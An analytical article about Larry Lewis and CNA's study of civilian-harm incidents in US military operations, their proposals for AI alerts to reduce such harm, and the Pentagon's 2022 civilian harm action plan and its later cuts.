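# Larry Lewis and CNA on Using AI to Reduce Civilian Harm in War

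## Larry Lewis, CNA and the record of civilian harm incidents

Larry Lewis is an analyst at CNA, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, who studies how military operations kill civilians by mistake. He argues that armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI) to protect civilians, as well as keeping AI itself from harming them. His evidence is a collection of about 2,000 incidents, mostly from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

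Lewis made the case most fully in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), written with his CNA colleague Andrew Ilachinski. The paper starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, which requires militaries not to direct attacks on civilians and to take all feasible precautions to spare them. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years on the first duty, asking whether an AI weapon could tell a fighter from a civilian. Lewis and Ilachinski complain that states have neglected the second. They use "civilian harm" to mean the death or injury of civilians, or damage to what civilians depend on. Their incident studies deal mostly with unintended harm.

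CNA runs the Center for Naval Analyses, the only federally funded research centre that serves the US Navy. According to CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), a short summary of the same study, it has nearly 700 staff and posts analysts to ships, bases and command centres. Lewis holds a doctorate in chemistry. According to his Just Security biography, *Larry Lewis*, he spent a decade leading many of the Pentagon's "lessons learned" studies. In 2010 he and Sarah Sewall of Harvard wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which General David Petraeus called "the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection".

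From 2015 to 2017, Lewis advised the State Department on civilian harm and helped draft President Obama's 2016 executive order on civilian casualties. Accounts of his role in the order differ. CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D* says he "authored" it, CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation* calls him "a primary author", and Lewis and Ilachinski mention CNA's work on two sections. The modest version is safer to repeat. He later founded CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence.

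CNA also states that its people have led or contributed to every US assessment of civilian harm mitigation. This is a strong credential, but it also means that most of the findings below come from one small group of analysts, whose clients include the Pentagon.

### From friendly fire to civilian casualties

CNA analysts first used the method to study friendly fire, which caused a significant share of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon set up a test programme to find out why it happened. The analysts reconstructed simulated friendly-fire incidents from live exercises, one by one, and then compared them to find recurring causes. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, they did the same with real cases, using investigation reports, press reports and the digital records of combat systems and data links.

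Civilians were also harmed in one of those cases. A pilot had linked information about a threat to the wrong place, where there were civilians and friendly troops. CNA calls this error misassociation, or sometimes miscorrelation. The earlier investigations had missed the error, which suggested to the analysts that their method could also explain civilian harm.

*Improving Lethal Action* (Lewis 2014) describes a case from the Afghan province of Uruzgan. On 21 February 2010 a US Special Forces team was waiting for daylight when it received intelligence that an enemy force was about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving towards the team and took them for that force. For three and a half hours the crew watched the vehicles change direction, stop for prayers, pick up a third vehicle and end up about 12 kilometres away. Trained imagery analysts at another base typed what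 they saw into a chat channel that the team could not read. They reported children, whom they also described as adolescents. The drone crew relayed this as "teenagers" and later as "military aged males", and also passed on a sighting of two weapons that the analysts had never reported. The team called in helicopters, whose pilots heard about weapons and men but not about children. The pilots fired, then stopped when people in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan suggests women, ran from the vehicles.

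Lewis lists seven contributing factors, including the broken chain of communication, a loose reading of "imminent" threat, and a lack of tactical patience, which means taking extra time to check a target and its surroundings when the situation allows. The crew watched for three and a half hours, but Lewis argues that they were eager to attack and described the vehicles in terms that seemed to satisfy the rules for doing so.

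Analysts can still draw the wrong lesson from reconstructing a single incident. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints after a few of them hurt civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the change led to a net increase in harm, because soldiers had lost one of their only ways to warn a driver. In the second step, analysts therefore pool the causes from many incidents. Their best source was the command-directed investigation, for which officers interviewed everyone involved. Lewis admits that even these investigations were flawed, because the investigators were looking for blame and different units asked different questions.

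### Counting harm

Casualty totals can mislead, so CNA also tracks a civilian harm rate:

*civilian harm rate = strikes that harm civilians ÷ all strikes*

Lewis gives an example using a closely related measure, casualties per operation. If casualties fall by 10 percent while the number of operations falls by half, the total improves, but the average operation causes 80 percent more casualties than before (0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8). He also shows how totals and rates can differ by comparing US counterterrorism operations in Pakistan and Yemen up to mid-2014, using figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The operations had killed at least 416 civilians in Pakistan and 152 in Yemen. Yet 19 percent of operations in Pakistan had killed civilians, against 15 percent in Yemen, and deadly incidents killed an average of 5.6 people in each country.

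Lewis and Ilachinski warn that the rate also varies with the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so a rise does not prove carelessness. The rate also does not show changes in the total number of incidents. If a force's strikes and incidents both triple, the rate stays the same.

In Iraq the main problem was "escalation of force", in which soldiers at checkpoints or in convoys fired on people or vehicles that seemed threatening. Such incidents harmed more than 500 civilians in the first half of 2005. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, puts this number at eight times the highest figure for Afghanistan over a similar period. US forces changed their procedures in mid-2005 and the harm dropped sharply. CNA analysed the data only after that drop, so Iraq is good evidence that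 such harm can fall quickly, but not that CNA's method reduced it.

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, began tracking civilian harm in late 2008. Its commander, General David McKiernan, believed that the allegations of civilian harm were false and wanted a systematic way to disprove them, according to *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024). Many of the allegations turned out to be true.

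The analysis that followed in 2009 explained why earlier efforts to reduce the toll had failed. Commanders had assumed that civilians died from collateral damage, meaning incidental harm from attacks on real military targets. But in about half the incidents, the attackers had misidentified the civilians themselves as the target. ISAF then revised its directive on air strikes and its checkpoint guidance, among other changes. CNA reports that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and kept falling.

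It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to the analysis. Lewis said in 2014 that the 2009 directive was not substantively different from its predecessors, but that commanders pressed it harder. He places the biggest improvement in 2010, when Petraeus issued a directive that drew on lessons from past incidents. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* lists new guidance, leadership, learning and analysis as parts of a single wave of reform, and there was no comparable force without them to use as a control. The baseline is also limited, since Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis considers Afghan numbers reliable only from 2009. Open Society Foundations notes that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell while its troop numbers and pace of operations rose, so a lull in the fighting cannot account for the whole decline.

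A later episode offers stronger evidence of cause and effect. CNA checked ISAF's figures every month, and in January 2011 its analysts saw harm rates worsening for several types of operation. They warned headquarters and explained the factors behind the trend. ISAF changed its operations, and both rates and numbers came back down. Rates often fall after a spike anyway, so this at most suggests that the warning helped, but it does show that monthly tracking can alert commanders to a worsening trend and let them respond.

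### The tree of causes

Lewis and Ilachinski built a tree of causes from the pooled incidents. It first divides cases by whether the attackers were aiming at a real military target. If they were not, the next branch separates attackers who misread what they saw from those who attached correct information to the wrong person, vehicle or place. If the target was real, the tree divides cases by whether the attackers expected the civilian harm and, if they did not, whether they were surprised by who was there or by what the weapon did. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) counts 12 pathways at the ends of the branches.

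| Main cause | Variant | Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Misperception | 1. Civilians behave in a way that looks threatening |
| | | 2. Civilians look like the enemy |
| | | 3. Another signature, such as phone signals or an informant's report, seems to match a threat |
| | Misassociation | 4. Correct information about a real target ends up on the wrong person, vehicle or place |
| Collateral damage | Anticipated | 5. Commanders expect the harm and accept it as lawful |
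| | Unanticipated presence | 6. Planners miss civilians who are already there |
| | | 7. Civilians arrive after the planners' estimate, and nobody updates it |
| | | 8. Attackers miss civilians in a fast-moving engagement |
| | | 9. Transient civilians move into the target area around the time of the attack |
| | Unanticipated effects | 10. The weapon misses |
| | | 11. The weapon hits but also damages neighbouring buildings or people |
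| | | 12. The strike sets off a second explosion |

The estimate in the seventh row is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of likely civilian harm that planners make before a strike. Days or weeks can pass between the forecast and the attack. The fourth pathway often begins when a surveillance crew following the right vehicle switches to a different one without noticing.

CNA states that every incident it analysed followed at least one of the 12 pathways in its tree. The tree excludes intentional and indiscriminate attacks by definition, which makes this result somewhat less impressive. Most incidents also have several causes. Lewis and colleagues group the underlying failures into poor communication, poor knowledge of where civilians are, false assumptions, and safer options that nobody considered. *Mistakes in War*, a legal study of US counterterrorism strikes, provides some outside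 support for the categories. Its headings include target misidentification, failure to detect civilians, secondary explosions, and civilians who entered the area after the weapon's release.

The first split matters most in practice because the remedies on one side do little for the other. Militaries have invested heavily in precision weapons, which help with pathways 10 and 11, but a precise weapon still kills the wrong people if the crew has misidentified them. Clearer warning signs at a checkpoint address the first pathway, while a wider camera view just before firing addresses the ninth. Lewis and Ilachinski's AI proposals likewise include a separate software alert for each kind of error.

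Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft. This was despite the fact that drones can watch a target for hours and carry guided missiles, and that US officials have called their strikes "surgical". Lewis blamed gaps in training, complicated chains of communication and poor awareness of the area around the target. Using small warheads could also increase the harm, because they did not always destroy the target the first time and the follow-up strike sometimes hit people who had come to help.

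Outsiders cannot check the tenfold figure. According to *Drones and Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, the study behind it remained classified apart from its executive summary. Lewis tried a similar comparison with public data from Yemen, where 27.5 percent of confirmed drone strikes killed civilians, compared with 7.5 percent of other operations. The difference is in the same direction, but some of the other operations may also have been drone strikes, and he calls the result tentative. Outsiders cannot check much of the incident record either, because the published studies give conclusions and selected cases, while the military keeps the operational files needed to repeat the count.

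### Does protecting civilians cost military effectiveness?

Lewis argues that caution can make a force better at fighting, in response to officers' frequent objection that it restricts them. The tree shows why. When soldiers attack civilians they have mistaken for the enemy, the real enemy usually gets away, so a force that makes fewer of these mistakes should also hit more of its intended targets.

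The main evidence comes from special operations in Afghanistan. Lewis and colleagues compared the rate of civilian harm over several years with the rate at which missions achieved their objective, usually capturing or killing a particular person. As the units adopted more protective tactics, civilian harm fell and the success rate rose. In CSIS's 2021 discussion *Improving Civilian Protection in Conflict*, Lewis added that fewer soldiers died as well, and called the supposed choice between these goals "a false dilemma".

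His 2014 figures for Pakistan and Yemen are less consistent. They cover six country-years, from 2012 to 2014, and compare civilian harm with success, measured by how often a strike killed a senior leader. Both measures improved in Pakistan in 2013 and worsened in Yemen in 2013 and 2014, which fits the idea that they move together. In the other three country-years, one improved while the other worsened, as the sceptical officer would expect. The data come from press reports, the numbers are small, and 2014 was incomplete, so the figures don't refute either view, but they suggest that the Afghan pattern is not automatic.

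Lewis and his colleagues concede that some attacks force a choice between achieving the objective and limiting the risk to civilians. CNA argues that protecting civilians can also help the mission, provided the military builds that protection into all its planning and operations and keeps learning from its mistakes. The argument is most convincing for misidentification, where the same error harms civilians and misses the intended target. It is weaker for collateral damage, because a crew that holds fire when a family walks past may lose its target.

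### Missing incidents and larger wars

Soldiers cannot report harm they do not know about. Lewis said at CSIS that aid groups or other outsiders first brought to light 58 percent of the civilian harm in Iraq and Syria that the US government eventually acknowledged. The problem is worst after air strikes with no troops on the ground to check. If a crew mistakes civilians for fighters and nobody visits the site, the military can record the strike as a success. Misidentification could therefore account for more than half of all civilian harm cases, and some of the successes in the effectiveness data could be false.

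These gaps remain. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, finds that the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has scrapped a records database. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that in 2025 the Pentagon also gutted the programme that grew out of its 2022 action plan on civilian harm.

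The other large gap, which Lewis and colleagues acknowledge, is that their incidents all come from lower-intensity operations, such as counterinsurgency and counterterrorism. To test whether the lessons apply to a war between large armies, they went back to data on friendly fire from the 2003 invasion of Iraq and from exercises simulating intense combat. The causes looked much alike in both settings, and they conclude that the basic failures of identification depend little on the type of war.

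Friendly fire is a case of mistaken identity, so it is a reasonable check on the half of the tree that covers misidentification. It is much less informative about the risk to families sheltering in buildings while an army fires at the volume and tempo that Lewis and colleagues expect in such a war. They recommend that the Pentagon run instrumented exercises to find out how the risks would differ.

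## The proposal to match AI tools to causes of harm

Lewis set out an early version of his proposal in 2018, during a summit in Geneva on how AI could help fields such as medicine, education and law enforcement. In Just Security's *AI-4-Good in War* he complained that the organisers had left out war. He suggested that AI could help soldiers tell civilians from fighters, watch target areas for signs that planners had underestimated collateral damage, and warn of damage to power and water supplies. He added that uncrewed systems could wait longer before firing and that AI could improve training. That year he also wrote a CNA report on human control of autonomous weapons, and he returned to the subject in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2020.

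The 2018 article lists ideas but doesn't analyze which errors kill civilians or which tool would address each error. Lewis and Ilachinski tried to supply that analysis in their 2022 report for CNA, using the incident record to identify problems before choosing software to address them. Their legal premise, that states had neglected the duty to take precautions, was gaining some support. In June 2021, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed that the UN talks on autonomous weapons look for ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians.

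### Two matrices

Lewis and Ilachinski start from the civilian protection life cycle, CNA's scheme for reducing harm at every stage of the use of force. The stages run from designing and planning a mission to carrying it out, assessing the damage, helping the victims and learning from the result. The scheme also covers the training and equipment that a military builds up over years. This widens the search for useful software far beyond the moment when a weapon is fired.

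They divided six of these stages into 26 protective actions, such as working out the civilian pattern of life, meaning people's normal movements and activity in a place. They compared these actions in a table with 33 classes of AI application, three from each of 11 fields such as computer vision, language processing and training. They marked a cell wherever they judged that the class of AI could reasonably support the action. Every action received at least two marks. Civilian pattern of life received the most, followed by tactical patience.

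Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge that they filled in the cells by their own judgement and chose three classes per field mostly for convenience. They still conclude that the number of marks points to a vast, largely untapped stock of measures that militaries could take immediately. The matrix can't support that conclusion, because a mark means only that two analysts found a link plausible. It doesn't show how well a tool works or how many people it would save. Some of their supporting examples involve real technologies that have little to do with spotting a family behind a wall, such as game-playing programs, drones that detect coughing, and a study that used Google's PageRank algorithm to find the most important species in a food web.

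The second matrix is more useful because it is based more closely on the incidents. It connects four leading causes of harm to nine mitigations, and each mitigation to the same classes of AI. Four of the mitigations are specific alerts, which the authors recommend as starting points. The other five are broader: tactical patience, a fuller picture of civilian patterns of life, and better collateral damage estimates, target selection and choice of weapons.

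Lewis and Ilachinski made this selection on the premise that AI is powerful but narrow, and suits only well-defined problems. They therefore set aside open-ended work, such as finding another way to achieve a mission or positioning forces so that they are less likely to need heavy fire near civilians, even though their first matrix gives these actions some of its highest counts. They kept tactical patience because software could follow a rule that calls for a pause whenever certain risk factors are present. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the diggers were children.

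The premise was reasonable in early 2022 but is now out of date. General-purpose models now interpret text and images together, draft plans, criticise them and carry out long tasks with little help. A planner could ask one for alternatives to an air strike, or have it search thousands of pages of reports for any mention of a clinic near the target. But such a system is much harder to test than a detector, because a tester can count how often a detector misses a red cross but has no known right answer for the best alternative to a raid. That difficulty is probably now a better reason to start with narrow alerts than the one Lewis and Ilachinski gave.

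### The four alerts

The arrival of **transient civilians** near a target was among the leading causes of harm in recent US operations, partly because drone operators often zoom in just before firing and can't see anyone approaching from the side. The proposed software would detect people and vehicles around the target in live video, compare them with those the crew already knew about, and warn of any new arrivals. Lewis and Ilachinski compare it to the object detection in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video.

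The software can only detect people who appear in the camera's footage. If the only camera has zoomed in, the detector and the crew will both miss a newcomer outside the frame, so the tool needs a second, wider view. It would also miss people under trees or indoors. Even a correct alert may come too late for the crew to abort the attack or steer the weapon away.

Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard tool for checking whether the scene has changed since planners made their collateral damage estimate. They proposed software that would compare the images used for the estimate with new ones taken shortly before the attack and flag differences that might mean people had arrived, such as extra cars beside a building.

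Shadows, weather and a different camera angle also change a picture, so some alerts would be false. More seriously, the comparison carries over any mistake in the original estimate. If a family was hiding in the building on both days, nothing has changed and no alert appears. Lewis and Ilachinski report confirmed cases of families sheltering in buildings during heavy fighting. They add that militaries do not calibrate their estimation models against the results of real strikes.

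**Misassociation.** The software would compare the vehicle on screen with earlier images of the target and warn the crew that they might have started following the wrong one. Similar cars would be hard to tell apart, particularly after one had passed out of sight. Misassociation can also happen when one crew gives a target's location to another, which then finds the wrong vehicle. The software would need data from both crews to catch that. If the first crew had identified the wrong person, the software would not detect the error, because it would only check that they were still following the same person.

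**Protected symbols.** The simplest of the four tools is software that would search the images from a targeting sensor for a red cross, red crescent or other accepted symbol, and alert the operator or the chain of command. Crews overlook these symbols when they are concentrating on a supposed threat. They may also be using infrared sensors, which do not show colour clearly, as CNA noted in 2023. Infrared is just as much of a problem for the software, and so are dust and faded paint. Some clinics have no symbol. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest adding signals made for machines, such as radar beacons.

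A symbol such as a red cross does not prove that a site or vehicle is protected, since a hospital can lose its protection and an enemy can paint the symbol on a tank. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which Lewis co-wrote, proposes checking the symbol against other evidence, including the vehicle's outline and reports from aid groups.

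Devitt and colleagues call such software a safety net because it can block an attack but never start one, so a protected site is in danger only if the operator and the software both miss it. If each misses one site in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But both may depend on the same infrared sensor, obscured by the same dust cloud, and if they always fail together, they will still miss one in ten. The drawback for the military is that the software will sometimes block a lawful attack. Devitt and colleagues expect this to happen rarely by accident, and want new legal restrictions on causing it deliberately.

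### What false alarms would cost

Neither paper gives error rates for these tools, so the following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Civilians enter the target area in 20 of 1,000 planned strikes. A detector catches 90 percent of those cases and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians enter | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Nobody enters | 49 | 931 | 980 |
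| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Nearly three quarters of the detector's alerts are false (49 of 67), even though the detector sounds accurate. Strikes with no newcomers are much more common than strikes with them, so they produce most of the alerts. If civilians entered in only 2 strikes out of 1,000, about one alert in 29 would be correct.

Whether this many false alerts is acceptable depends on how much harm a pause could do. If a crew can check the screen in half a minute and the target is staying put, 49 needless checks are worth making to get 18 correct warnings. Soldiers under fire may not have half a minute. A less sensitive detector would give fewer false alerts but miss more civilians. Even the 18 correct warnings may not all prevent a strike, because the crew must have time to act and must take the alert seriously, which becomes harder after a run of false ones.

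### The Kabul strike

Lewis and Ilachinski applied their framework to the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The United States announced that it had hit the vehicle of a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, who was threatening the airport during the evacuation. Reporters then found that the driver was an aid worker whose organisation was registered with USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. The blast had also killed a family in the courtyard where the car was. The US military later acknowledged that the strike had killed ten civilians, including children.

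Lewis and Ilachinski wrote while the military was still investigating, and their list of causes is provisional. They say the crew mistook the driver for a bomber because of how he looked and behaved, and that it failed to account for civilians moving into the area. An alert about those civilians might have given decision-makers a reason to look again, and software could have paused the attack automatically.

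But this alert addresses only the second error. A crew that still believed the driver was a bomber might have waited for the others to leave the courtyard and then killed only him. Or commanders might have decided that the threat to the airport justified the risk to the family, and fired anyway.

The third tool they suggest, a fuller civilian pattern of life, comes closer to addressing the original mistake. The car reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises that day. US analysts record visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a target, but they had no equivalent process for recording visits to places that suggest a person is harmless. Recording the stop at the aid office would have given them some evidence that the driver was innocent, though not proof.

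The authors call the case a "validating step" for their findings and add that much more work is needed. The case shows only that the framework has a tool for each error they found in one real strike. It cannot show that an alert would have appeared in time or that anyone would have obeyed it. Nor can one strike that harmed civilians show how often the tools would raise false alarms in strikes that didn't. A stronger test would be to run the software on stored video from many strikes, including ones that harmed no civilians, and have the testers count the alerts before learning how each strike ended.

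### Where the civilian data would come from

In Kabul, the pattern-of-life tool would have needed the aid office's address. Militaries often lack such information, and CNA describes the civilian environment as "a blind spot for targeting". Aid groups do send their locations to armed forces, but the procedures differ from one war to the next, the systems are incompatible, and reports arrive late or contain errors.

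USAID was leading development of a remedy, the Human Security Information System. Hospitals, aid groups and others would enter their own locations or have a trusted agent do it. The system would put the entries into a standard format that military systems could import directly over data links. Planners could then use this information to update no-strike lists, which record sites that forces must not attack, and to balance a pattern of life built mainly from information about threats.

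The system would store its entries on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, so investigators could later check what a military had been told and when. Devitt and colleagues present the system as a real-world case of the network they propose. They acknowledge that blockchain cannot show whether the people using it are honest. They also describe Whiteflag, an open standard for sending similar messages over a blockchain. Whiteflag had reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means that it worked but still needed operational trials.

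In 2023 the Human Security Information System was still in development. The US government closed USAID as a separate agency in July 2025, and it is unclear whether any military ever used the system.

Better data would not always have been enough. When US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, the hospital had already reported its location and was on the no-strike list. Devitt and colleagues point out that this was a short-notice strike to defend troops on the ground, and that consulting the list works less well in such conditions. An automatic warning when a crew aims at a listed site might have solved this problem, whereas a longer list would not have.

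### What anyone has tested

Lewis has had more success winning agreement than finding test results. In 2023 he and Daphné Richemond-Barak of Reichman University spoke at REAIM, a conference in The Hague on military AI, and asked their audience to respond to a series of statements. Almost everyone agreed that AI can reduce civilian harm in war, but 60 percent disagreed that it can help end conflicts and maintain peace. In their account for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the speakers say they spent most of their time on civilian harm and think their evidence persuaded people. They don't report an earlier vote or the number of participants, so it is unclear whether the talk changed anyone's mind. The exercise also didn't test whether the tools work.

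For field evidence, Lewis and Ilachinski rely on a footnote, where they state without giving results that experiments by the Australian armed forces had shown that recognizing protected symbols was useful. Devitt and colleagues describe related Australian work in more detail. They show a standard object detector finding tents and trucks at a mobile military hospital, along with the red crosses on them, but only as an illustration. The trials they describe, by the companies Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, were about detecting surrender. The software picked out a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands up, away from a rifle.

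They publish no error rates for either task. The pictures show that software can find a clear red cross in suitable footage, but not how often it would miss a faded one at night. Riotact (2023) reported that by June 2023 researchers at UNSW Canberra were using vision software that could detect the red cross and red crescent.

Some of the same researchers later studied what happens after the software has labelled an object. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 54 Australian officer cadets watched short video clips of a person holding either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Another 27 cadets saw blurred versions. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels that imitated an AI system's output.

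The labels made no statistically significant difference in either group, but the object did. In one set of clear clips, the researchers estimated that the chance of a correct decision fell from 94 percent to 32 percent when a man in military clothing held an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. By that estimate, most cadets would have shot the man with the camera, and replacing a wrong label with the right one did not change the figure. Lewis wants AI to prevent this sort of misidentification.

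These results do not show that soldiers will ignore good alerts. The samples were small, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The cadets also had about 20 seconds for each clip, and some felt no urgency. More importantly, eight of the 24 clips carried correct labels and eight carried wrong ones. Because the labels were wrong half the time, the cadets had good reason to ignore them, and many said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80 percent of the time.

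## The Pentagon's 2022 action plan and what became of it

Experiments on a few dozen cadets can't settle whether such tools protect civilians. The US military could run much larger trials. On 25 August 2022, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin signed the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP), a plan to create an office well placed to arrange such trials.

Austin had ordered the plan in a memo of 27 January. InterAction's *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) says the memo followed worrying press reports and demands from civil society for an urgent overhaul. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2022) described more than 20 years of repeated harm without meaningful accountability or learning. Congress had already required the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, to put a senior civilian in charge of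 policy on civilian casualties. Work on a department-wide policy began in January 2020, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

### What the plan ordered

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) has 11 objectives and 133 actions, spread over fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Most were scheduled early, with 26 in fiscal 2022, which ended five weeks after Austin signed the plan, and 73 in fiscal 2023. The plan called for 166 initial posts, including 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which would train staff, study incidents and support commanders during operations.

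Most of the other posts were for the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or in a field such as cyber warfare. Civilian environment teams would study the people and infrastructure around possible targets. Each command's team would eventually have an intelligence analyst, an expert on the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. Assessment cells would work out whether a strike had harmed civilians.

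The plan also gave the commands red teams, whose members challenge their colleagues' assumptions. These teams were its main remedy for misidentification, which the plan linked to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's beliefs. Other remedies included training and clearer rules on how certain an identification must be. The red teams would work mostly at headquarters, so they would probably help more with planned strikes than with a sudden engagement like the one in Uruzgan.

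The alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed may come too late to stop an attack. One technical action in the plan relevant to this problem required the Pentagon's acquisition office to rewrite a safety standard so that reviews of future weapons would consider features such as a way to abort after launch. The office changed the standard in September 2023.

The binding policy followed on 21 December 2023, nearly four years after the Pentagon began work on it. DoD Instruction 3000.17, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), covers every US operation in which force could harm civilians, apart from detention. It assigns permanent duties to each office, including assessing reports of harm and responding to the people affected. Its drafters expressly denied that treaties or customary law required these steps, so a later secretary could rewrite the instruction.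 But Congress had already required a policy on civilian casualties and, in the defence act for fiscal 2023, the centre itself, so no secretary could lawfully abolish either unless the law changed.

### CNA's part

Much of the plan resembles CNA's work. It treats misidentification as a separate problem from collateral damage. It also requires a database that would let analysts compare causes across many incidents, as CNA had done by hand. According to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025), the centre's staff joined a Pentagon working group on collateral damage estimates in 2024 and pointed out that the method had gaps for secondary explosions and transient civilians. Both are pathways in CNA's tree of causes.

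The ideas the plan shares with CNA's work don't prove that it drew on that work, and none of the plan's actions mentions CNA. The 2022 report by Lewis and Ilachinski cannot have prompted the plan, because Austin's memo came out the month before. Pentagon officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that nine studies published from 2013 to 2022 were fundamental to the plan. The GAO found that the plan captured 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations.

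The DoD Inspector General's list of the nine studies' publishers includes the RAND Corporation, the Joint Staff, Army Forces Command and two inspectors general, but not CNA. However, the earliest study dates from April 2013, and Lewis wrote his study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff that year. He probably influenced the plan through that study, which was published under another organisation's name.

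CNA was a likely source of the programme's ideas, and the documents show that after 2022 it was also a contractor to the programme. The Pentagon's office for special operations and low-intensity conflict asked CNA for the 2024 report on large wars by Lewis and colleagues. CNA produced it under a federal contract to support the plan. In early 2025 the centre and CNA ran a classified wargame for the US command in the Pacific.

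### AI in the plan and at the centre

AI appears in only one of the 133 actions. That action required the Pentagon's research office to report, using existing resources, on technologies that could reduce civilian harm, including "artificial intelligence/machine learning and augmented reality". The 2023 instruction gave the same office a continuing duty to advise on "existing and emerging technologies" and to pursue tools that combine drone feeds and other sensor data to show commanders where civilians are. These provisions allowed for the alerts described in the CNA report but did not order anyone to build one.

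The Department of Defense's *Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2024) describes a planned division for innovation and technology at the centre. In fiscal 2024, two contracted analysts studied how new technology, including AI, might help protect civilians, and supported tests in experiments and exercises.

Dan Mahanty, the centre's director of learning, set out its thinking in September 2024 in *AI & SE*, a set of slides on AI and systems engineering. The slides list ways in which military AI could itself harm civilians. A system might learn an accidental correlation or raise a false positive, its users might trust it too much, or an enemy might feed it false data. The slides also list protective uses, including monitoring objects, tracking the movement of displaced people, issuing alerts and searching public and military data for signs of harm after a strike. Several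 of these uses match Lewis and Ilachinski's ideas. But the slides contain no test results, and one of the next steps was to clarify how well such applications should perform. Without a performance standard, a developer would not know how many missed civilians or false alarms were acceptable.

By 2025 the centre had built two things. The more widely usable was a layer of civilian information for Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software that US commands use to see the battlefield and plan strikes. Targeting, intelligence and civil affairs staff could all consult the layer. A defence official told Turse that it gave civilians a "better layer of protection". The centre also adapted it for military purposes beyond protecting civilians, which may have made commands more willing to adopt it.

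The other was an AI assistant, still a prototype. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), which covers fiscal 2025 and uses the administration's new name for the Pentagon, says that the centre added its own knowledge base to AskSage, the Army's general AI platform. Staff could then use the assistant to analyse information about the civilian environment during an operation. The report doesn't describe using it to judge whether a strike has killed civilians, though Turse's description of it as a way to speed up assessments might suggest that use.

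The centre and a company tested a version connected to Maven during Scarlet Dragon, an exercise by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Civil affairs staff, who deal with the local population, cut the time needed to validate civilian information by 97 percent. Three other corps then asked for improved versions.

The figure measures only speed. The annual report doesn't give the original time, the number of records or the share that the staff got right. If the assistant wrongly confirms that a school is still a barracks, the staff make the same mistake sooner. Faster checking could still protect civilians if it lets a small team examine buildings it would otherwise skip. To find out, the Army could give the same records, some with planted errors, to one team with the assistant and one without, and count the errors each team catches. Even a good result would apply only to the data that planners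 use, and the test wouldn't cover the four alerts.

### The cuts

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in early 2025, considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality", according to officials cited in Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). He offered his top commanders three options: cut 65 percent of the programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme.

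No commander voted for closure. The nine chose the mildest cut on offer, though not all of them wanted a cut. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, pressed to keep its whole staff of 16. Its leaders warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentification and make US strikes less efficient. Lewis makes the same argument about military effectiveness.

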